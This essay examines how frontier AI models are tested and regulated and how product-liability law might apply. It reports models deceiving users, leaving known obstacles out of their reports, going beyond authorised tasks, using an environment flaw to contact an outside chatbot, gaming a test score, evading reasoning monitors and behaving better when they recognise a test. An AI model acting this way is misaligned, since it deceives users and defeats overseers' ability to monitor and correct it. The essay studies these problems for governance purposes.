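Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things nobody wants it to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" dangerous capability before releasing it, and a "Critical" rating requires safeguards during development as well. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). OpenAI still released it in September, with stronger safeguards.

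Testers also red-team a model, trying to provoke harmful behaviour with single messages, longer conversations and instructions hidden in material the model will read. This testing showed that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting such attacks, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses (Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Alignment tests examine whether a model stays within its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's test results, covers whether it obeys warnings, whether it exploits a planted trap while stuck on a hard hacking problem, and whether it deceives a user when its search tool is broken. Another test replays records of programming work by OpenAI's staff to predict how the model would behave in real use. The company also uses simulated users to test conversations about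 mental health. These conversations are closer to what happened to Adam Raine than single questions are.

OpenAI also has outside groups test its most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

OpenAI makes the final decision itself, and its framework does not require an outsider's approval. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

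### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on alignment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that it had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

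These faults are worse together. Suppose a small company asks a model to delete duplicate customer records, and the model also deletes some that merely look out of date. The company can restore those records if the model's report includes them, but if the report covers only the duplicates, the company may not find out until a customer complains.

OpenAI gave up a planned product because of test results, which is good evidence that its tests can affect a release. Earlier, it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update only after the public had started using it. The company also had a moral duty to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra if it believed the model would deceive the people relying on it, whether or not the law required it.

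The bar itself is much harder to judge, because "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify how much deception OpenAI would have accepted. The company released a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the system card's highlights, which Mowshowitz goes through, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the highlights don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved model or whether it applied the same standard to both.

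### What a safety case would have to prove

OpenAI wants to move from separate test results towards safety cases, the structured arguments that some developers of self-driving cars already use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

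Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe several arguments a developer could make. Three of them are:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the developer's safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but would not try to.

OpenAI can no longer argue that its best models are safe because they lack dangerous hacking abilities, since it rates those abilities Critical. It has to show that its controls work, that the models are trustworthy, or some combination of the two.

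An incident on 20 September illustrates the difficulty with control. An agent in training used a flaw in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a safety case would also need evidence about how quickly people decide to give that order.

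Monitoring is also becoming less reliable. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to be of little value soon, but accepts that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

The argument from trustworthiness depends on alignment tests. Their results are useful only if the model behaves consistently, it behaves the same way outside a test, and the tests measure the right thing.

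### High scores and unreliable answers

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, count a question as solved if the model answers it correctly once. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, looks for mistakes that this scoring misses. The researchers collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

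The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the five averaged 86%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped far less with these than with text. They conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

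The size of the fall is not surprising. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time, and its mistakes are independent, it will be right five times in a row with probability

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

The probability of getting 50 steps in a row right is only about 22%. Real mistakes are not independent, since a model may always fail one question and never another, but the calculation shows why an impressive score can still be too low for an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

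The purpose of a test determines whether a model's best or worst result matters more. For a dangerous capability, the best result is more important, because a criminal can try a hundred times and use the one attempt that works. A parent asking how much medicine to give a child depends on the worst result. A developer that reports only the best result therefore helps regulators assess misuse but gives that parent almost no useful information.

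### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on the c statistic, the measure used for the sepsis alarm, and people scored 0.92.

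Models also appear to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test.

Newer models recognise tests more often. In one contrived test in 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness. Models probably recognise tests more often than these results show, because they can do so without writing it down. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo concluded GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI said it would probably fail to notice if the model deliberately underperformed.

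Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. The developer will then measure

0.1 × 2% = 0.2%

which is a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The rule of three cannot correct for this.

Tests that replay staff's programming work are more realistic than an invented story about a company with a dark secret, so they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI also reviews alerts from its staff's use of a model before public release, but staff are not typical users. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

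### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Validity is hard to establish for qualities such as "reasoning", "harmlessness" or "alignment", which people define in different ways.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Many of the benchmarks lacked a clear or agreed definition of the quality they were meant to measure. Only about one in six used statistical tests to compare models, so some reported improvements may have been due to chance.

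In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general abilities. A developer could therefore report that a new model is safer when it is mainly better at answering questions, and a more capable model may be more dangerous in other ways.

The biology tests for GPT-6.2 Astra show that a careful test can still be far removed from the danger it concerns. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results were kept private, the model could not have seen them in training, but a score based on so few results is imprecise. If a model classified 14 of them correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 85%. OpenAI describes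 the test as exploratory.

In another test, by an outside company called Sequitur Research, the model modified the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The model shouldn't be tested on a dangerous virus, but readers can draw conclusions about weapons from this result only by assuming that it would do about as well in a real laboratory and with a dangerous organism.

### What three state laws require

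California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on the developers of the most capable models, not on the organisations that use those models.

| Law | Applies from | Notable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
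| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

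New York's law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws sets a minimum result that a model must achieve in safety tests. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Colorado made a similar change when it replaced its duty of care with duties to disclose.

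If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite the test results, California would have had to show that the company broke its own framework, failed to publish required information or misled the public. A framework that lets leadership decide whether it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk is harder to break than one that promises to hold back any model that deceives users in more than 1% of test tasks. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, also says that the company expects its approach to evolve and will update the document. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes material changes and its reasons for them.

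The Illinois audits could make these promises more reliable, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described. But if auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself falls far below this threshold. His family would still have to rely on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law.

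### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
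| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR seem better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator with broad access can follow up a surprising document. An agreed scope is more likely to leave out a danger that neither side thought of. OpenAI's advantage is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

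In its first results under these terms, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that could read only public documents would have had trouble establishing this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could make the danger worse, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

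Neither company's announced terms give an evaluator the power to stop a release, and no American state yet requires this kind of access. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to keep working may hesitate to embarrass that developer. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, but having a regulator choose the evaluator would remove more of the pressure to please the developer.

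In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills: SB 813, which would set up a process for recognising qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would introduce registration and independence rules for AI auditors (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Flexible rules and fixed standards

OpenAI argues for mandatory national rules that can change as the technology does. Its policy paper on democratic governance proposes agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them later, based on experience. The Hugging Face incident supports this approach because it revealed a danger that OpenAI's controls had not contained. In August OpenAI called its own safety framework outdated and began rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a legislature had written the old framework into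 law, developers might have spent years complying with requirements they knew were inadequate.

A fixed test also becomes less useful once developers know what is in it, because they can train a model on similar questions until it passes without making it safer in other situations. The weaknesses in current benchmarks make this worse, because a legal pass mark on an invalid test would give official approval to a score that does not show whether a model is safe.

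The case for fixed standards starts with who decides whether to release a model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company under pressure from investors could decide differently next time, and it can rewrite an inconvenient framework as easily as an outdated one. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, concedes that leading developers "largely set their own rules".

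OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) summarises a proposal for common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

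The arguments are stronger for flexibility in what the tests contain, and for fixed rules on who sets the pass mark and what happens when a model fails. A law could therefore let the tests change but require a developer to write down its pass marks before it sees the results, have an outside body approve them, and hold back a model that fails until that body agrees the developer has fixed the problem. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have designed the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but it could not have decided afterwards that the result was good enough for release. The EU is already due to require developers of hiring software to set their thresholds in advance.

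## Where the comparison with product safety holds and where it fails

The law divides the work of testing and explaining models very differently from case to case:

| Case | Who owed the duty | Testing required | Explanation required | What neither revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK's phone contract | Credit agency | None under the right she used | How it used her data to reach the result | Whether its account was true |
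| Epic's sepsis alarm | Developer | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, for a medical device | Basis for the advice, for software outside device review | That it barely worked before doctors suspected sepsis |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Developer, alongside the driver | Self-certification to federal standards | None | Whether the software suppressed the brakes |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | Developer | No specific test | None | Whether the chatbot caused his death |
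| Hiring software in Colorado, from 2027 | Developer informs employer, employer informs applicant | None | The software's role in the decision | A pattern against older applicants |
| Hiring software in the EU | Developer tests, employer explains | Thresholds set in advance, from December 2027 | The software's role and the main elements of the decision | Whether the thresholds were meaningful |
| The most capable models | Developer | Evaluation in the EU, published frameworks in some American states | None to individuals | How a model behaves when it does not recognise a test |

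Opacity accounts for only some of the gaps. A perfect explanation of the model would have settled the disputes about CK's score and Tesla's brakes. But even with one, a court would not have known whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT, and Epic's formula was readable all along.

Ordinary products can raise the same difficulties as models. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, car makers change the software in cars they have already sold, and chemical companies sell solvents for dozens of purposes. A difficulty that models share with these products can't show that product safety is the wrong comparison.

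### A specification to test against

An engineer can check a bolt against its drawing, but a machine-learning model has no equivalent design to check it against. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) names several methods that give engineers confidence in safety-critical software but do not transfer to such models, including formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification.

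Drugs have no such specification either, but a trial can still test them because researchers agree on an outcome, such as survival after 28 days. Many predictive models have a similar outcome to check.

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that testing a model is more orderly than testing ordinary software. A conventional program can fail at any point on any path through its code, and there are far too many paths to check. A neural network represents a smooth function, so a test result for one input is evidence of how the model will handle similar inputs. This evidence is only partly reliable because, as Choi acknowledges, models often do worse in real use than in tests, and attackers can provoke strange behaviour.

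Generative models are harder to test mainly because people use them for so many things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical outcome or an airworthiness standard. A developer can avoid much of this disagreement by limiting what the model is used for. If a chatbot only answers questions about doses, the developer could use published dosing guidelines to check its answers, even if nobody could explain them.

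### Test conditions that resemble real use

Drug trials often differ from ordinary use. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, cites research showing that Black patients remained under-represented in American trials despite a 2015 FDA plan to make trials more diverse. Regulators partly make up for such gaps by approving each drug for particular uses and monitoring its effects afterwards.

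A general-purpose model can be used for many different tasks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, points out that researchers could build up evidence about older crime-prediction tools because each had a narrow task. A police force that wants to check a general-purpose model for its own task may have to do original research.

Regulators can deal with a product that has many uses, as they do with chemicals. Dichloromethane, a solvent, can strip paint, decaffeinate coffee and help to make medicines, and no single test could show that it is safe for all of these. The European Union bans it in paint strippers sold to the public but lets factories use it under controlled conditions. Suppliers of larger quantities of hazardous chemicals must also describe how to use them safely, and a customer with a different use generally has to assess the risks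 itself or ask the supplier to cover that use. This fits *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the history of car safety to argue that people can judge safety only in the context of use.

Evidence from one use transfers less well to another for a language model than for a chemical. A solvent is equally toxic in a factory and in a bathroom, and only people's exposure to it changes. But a language model may summarise witness statements well and be hopeless at judging which witness is lying. This difference would remain even for a general-purpose model whose internal workings people could understand.

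### A product that changes after sale

Tesla's recall of 2 million cars showed that an ordinary product can change after sale. Unlike a drug maker, which can't alter the pills it has sold, a software developer can also make its product safer by correcting every copy overnight.

Developers also have some choice about whether a model changes. According to Sharkey, the FDA at first approved only AI devices with "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. One of the earliest, approved in 1995, rechecked cervical smears.

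People can discover new capabilities in a model after its release, even if the model is locked. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such discoveries among the features that undermine traditional safety arguments. The same thing happens with drugs. Doctors used aspirin for pain long before they learned that it helps to prevent heart attacks. Product safety law deals with such discoveries through post-market monitoring, but *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the FDA include a plan for it. The problem there is that companies and regulators are not doing what product safety law already recommends.

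### A defect and a safer alternative

Opacity matters more when an injured person has to identify a defect. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to find and fix a design defect in an AI system, whether the law calls the system a product or a service. Dynamite is easier to deal with because people know its dangers and can take precautions.

But the defect can lie in the system around the model. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the feasibility of a safer design, such as one with better content filters, is evidence of a defect. Similarly, the jury in the Tesla case did not need to understand Autopilot's vision software to consider the lack of limits on where Autopilot worked.

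Drugs can also have faults that nobody knows how to remove, because a side effect may come from the same chemistry as the benefit. Under a comment on Section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, an unavoidably unsafe product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and warnings. A developer might want the same protection for an opaque model, but should first have to show that a filter, an age check or a narrower use could not have prevented the harm.

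Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, would ask whether a safety feature performed more dangerously than adequately warned consumers expected. Under this test, a single harmful reply does not prove a malfunction, so the law would not punish developers for adding safeguards that sometimes fail. The test works better for users than for bystanders. For example, no warning to Tesla's customers could have shaped the expectations of Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car.

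Where opacity hides the faulty part and there is no second design to compare, an injured person needs help with proof.

### Lost opportunities and unfair treatment

The comparison fails most clearly for people like CK and the Denver bookkeeper, because product liability rarely covers their losses. Sharkey concedes in a footnote that damage to reputation and unfair portrayal are not classic product harms.

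A model can also treat people unfairly while working as intended. Choi separates harm caused by a model's mistakes from harm caused by a model that accurately reproduces an existing pattern. A credit score might predict defaults correctly, leaving no malfunction for an engineer to find, and still make it harder for poor families to escape poverty.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, of a type that affects about 200 million Americans a year. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients. Hilbert also mentions a hiring system that rejected women over 54 and men over 59. One line of ordinary code could do that, so opacity doesn't create this kind of unfairness, though it can help hide it.

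Testing across groups would catch both problems. The bookkeeper still would not learn from it that the software had the wrong date for her last job, because one wrong date barely changes an average. Drug regulation offers no solution, since it never had to give patients reasons for a decision about them. The law therefore also has to give people a right to reasons when a model helps to judge them.

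### Different behaviour under test

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an AI agent can change its strategy during a test to get a better score, which ordinary software does not normally do.

Products have been made to cheat on tests before. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution properly only while the test lasted. But people at the company had arranged this, and investigators could look for it in the code. GPT-6 Astra also recognised many of its tests, though nobody is known to have designed it to do so. A large part of the difference is that OpenAI could not simply read the model's weights to find out what else it would do differently outside tests.

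Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. Developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use, but by then a model may already have harmed someone.

Testing a model can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In what appears to be the same incident, Hilbert describes about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, all to raise a test score. A car maker's crash test poses little risk to anything but the car. Clinical trials are a better comparison because they put people at risk, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites their independent review and monitoring as a mature model for AI.

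### Separating the causes

| Difficulty | Main cause | Ordinary product that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about what to measure | General purpose | Chemicals, in part |
| Tests do not resemble use | General purpose | Drugs |
| An update makes old tests unreliable | Change after release | Cars |
| One fault affects millions of people | Scale | Drugs and cars |
| Nobody can point to the faulty part | Opacity | Drugs |
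| A person loses an opportunity unfairly | Use in decisions about people | None of these |
| Behaviour changes under test without anyone intending it | Opacity and advanced capabilities | None of these |

Scale actually strengthens the comparison. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hilbert applies this to 900 million weekly users:

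0.0007 × 900,000,000 = 630,000 people

The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but even a rare fault in how it responds to them could affect many people. Courts developed strict product liability partly because mass production created risks on this scale. Sharkey would therefore treat mass-marketed chatbots as products, but might treat an agent that a developer customised for one law firm as a service.

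### What carries over and what is missing

Outcome testing carries over well to predictive models with a measurable result and to generative models with a narrow task. Incident reporting also carries over with little adaptation. Civil aviation companies must report certain safety incidents, and organisations and authorities share the information, so one airline can learn from another's near miss. A hospital that finds a fault in a sepsis alarm could warn other hospitals in the same way.

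A developer that runs a model on its own computers can recall it more easily than a carmaker can recall a car. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a sycophantic update within days. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

Shifting the burden of proof to the company is the best remedy for opacity in injury cases. Hilbert proposes presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The EU's Product Liability Directive already does something similar.

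If nobody can establish the cause, a compensation fund may work better. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines to pay people they may have injured. About 60% of the awards come from settlements without a government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for chatbots could pay families like the Raines sooner, but it would put less pressure on careless developers unless families could also sue. Hilbert sees such funds as an addition to liability for fault.

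A warning label is not enough to limit how people use a model. American doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, but they are trained and have a duty to the patient. No one with similar training and duties decides whether an employer should use a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The law has to make someone test the model for that use first, or keep employers from using it that way. The AI Act does part of this by treating a company that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool as the developer of a high-risk system.

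### Sharkey's product liability framework

Sharkey would combine review before sale and monitoring afterwards with product liability lawsuits, as American law does for medical products. The best argument for this is that lawsuits produce information. When fracking (extracting gas by cracking rock) was new, nobody knew enough about its risks to write ideal rules. Sharkey argues that in such a period, lawsuits by injured people can uncover risks and test remedies, and regulators can later turn those remedies into general rules.

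Sharkey also offers a way to deal with opaque models. Courts would ask only who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, without having to trace each output to its source inside the model. In the sepsis case, that would be Epic for the choice of training data and the hospital for the alarm threshold.

It is not always clear which company should be responsible for preventing a harm. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered companies that had made equipment such as turbines and pumps, to which others later added parts containing asbestos. The justices agreed that it mattered who was best placed to prevent the harm, but six concluded that the equipment makers had a duty to warn, while three thought the duty belonged to the makers of the asbestos parts. The developer of a chatbot and a company that builds a medical app on it could have the same argument.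 On Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a review of Sharkey's work adds that what counts as a cheap way to prevent harm depends on a society's tastes.

Strict review can also take away the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval process blocks most product liability claims against a device. Clearance through the 510(k) process, which took the FDA an average of 20 hours compared with 1,200 for full approval, does not. A patient harmed by Bayesian Health's sepsis alarm, which the FDA cleared through 510(k), could therefore probably sue. Sharkey would let claims against fully approved devices proceed if the plaintiff raised evidence of risk that the FDA had not considered.

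The main objection is that this framework does little for people who lose a job or a loan. Sharkey's more recent work is less committed to a single solution. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that the setting should determine whether negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation applies.

### Choi's comparison with professional malpractice

Choi would look more closely at the people who build models. They choose a learning method, collect data and decide when to stop training, often by trial and error. Their work is therefore somewhat like medicine, where a court usually judges a doctor by the profession's customary practice and does not ask a jury whether that practice was reasonable.

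For Choi, this standard suits an occupation that meets three conditions:

- The work requires judgement because the science is uncertain.
- Bad results are inevitable even when people do the work competently.
- Society depends on the service despite those results.

The comparison is persuasive about the risk of judging developers in hindsight. After a death, a jury may fault any choice that contributed to it, even one that a competent developer could have made. Malpractice law protects reasonable differences of opinion and still lets courts punish incompetence.

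Choi did not think AI met the third condition in 2024, and preferred strict liability for the time being. American law treated flying similarly in the 1930s, when planes were hard to control and not yet common or essential. AI is now common, with 900 million people using ChatGPT every week. It may not be essential in the way doctors are, but its spread has weakened Choi's case for strict liability.

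A malpractice standard would judge developers by their industry's customs, which may be poor. If most developers tested their sepsis alarms on patients whom doctors were already treating, Epic could have defended its first version by showing that it had done the same. Florida's rule in the Tesla case, under which industry standards are evidence but not conclusive, seems better for a young industry. Malpractice law also developed around people who seek a professional's help, so it fits CK's case less well, because she never asked Dun & Bradstreet to score her.

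### Herbosch and ordinary negligence

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that opacity and unpredictability do not prevent negligence law from applying, because a defendant only has to foresee the type of harm. Negligence covers both developers and deployers, and applying it does not require deciding whether a chatbot is a product. A hospital could be negligent if it chose an unsuitable alarm or failed to supervise it. Herbosch adds that a system people can explain is generally the more reasonable choice, which would give developers and deployers a legal incentive to choose explainable systems.

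American courts sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions about doses a year, and one answer in 10 million causes an injury costing $200,000. The expected harm is 10 × $200,000 = $2 million a year. If a check costing $500,000 would prevent all ten injuries, the developer is negligent to omit it. The developer can estimate these figures from tests and incident reports without understanding the model.

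The example also shows the main weakness of negligence. If the check costs $3 million, the developer can reasonably omit it, and ten injured people a year receive no compensation. Strict liability would make the developer compensate them as a cost of selling the chatbot. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favours keeping strict liability available for cases where nobody can locate the fault.

Causation can also be hard to prove, but Herbosch points to solutions in medical law. Suppose a patient with sepsis has a 40% chance of survival, a careless failure of the alarm reduces it to 25%, and she dies. Her family cannot show that she would probably have lived. Under the "loss of chance" doctrine, which some American courts accept, they might recover 15% of the full damages. Courts rarely apply the doctrine outside medicine, so they would have to extend it to help most people harmed by models.

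In principle, Herbosch would prefer strict liability to negligence for developers, except where a deployer freely and knowingly accepted the risk, or where much of the benefit goes to the wider public, as with self-driving cars. An insurance scheme could then spread the cost. Herbosch also suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring in strict liability. Epic's alarm shows how hard it would be to decide which data counts as poor, because its billing records could have been accurate and still have measured the wrong thing.

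*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms, and a single rule seems unlikely to suit every case. Product liability with a shifted burden of proof fits bodily injuries from mass-marketed models, and negligence fits a hospital's or employer's careless use of a model. Neither does much for a rejected applicant, who still depends on discrimination law and a right to reasons for the decision. A general-purpose chatbot could fall under all of these rules, so who owes which duty has to depend on what it was used for.
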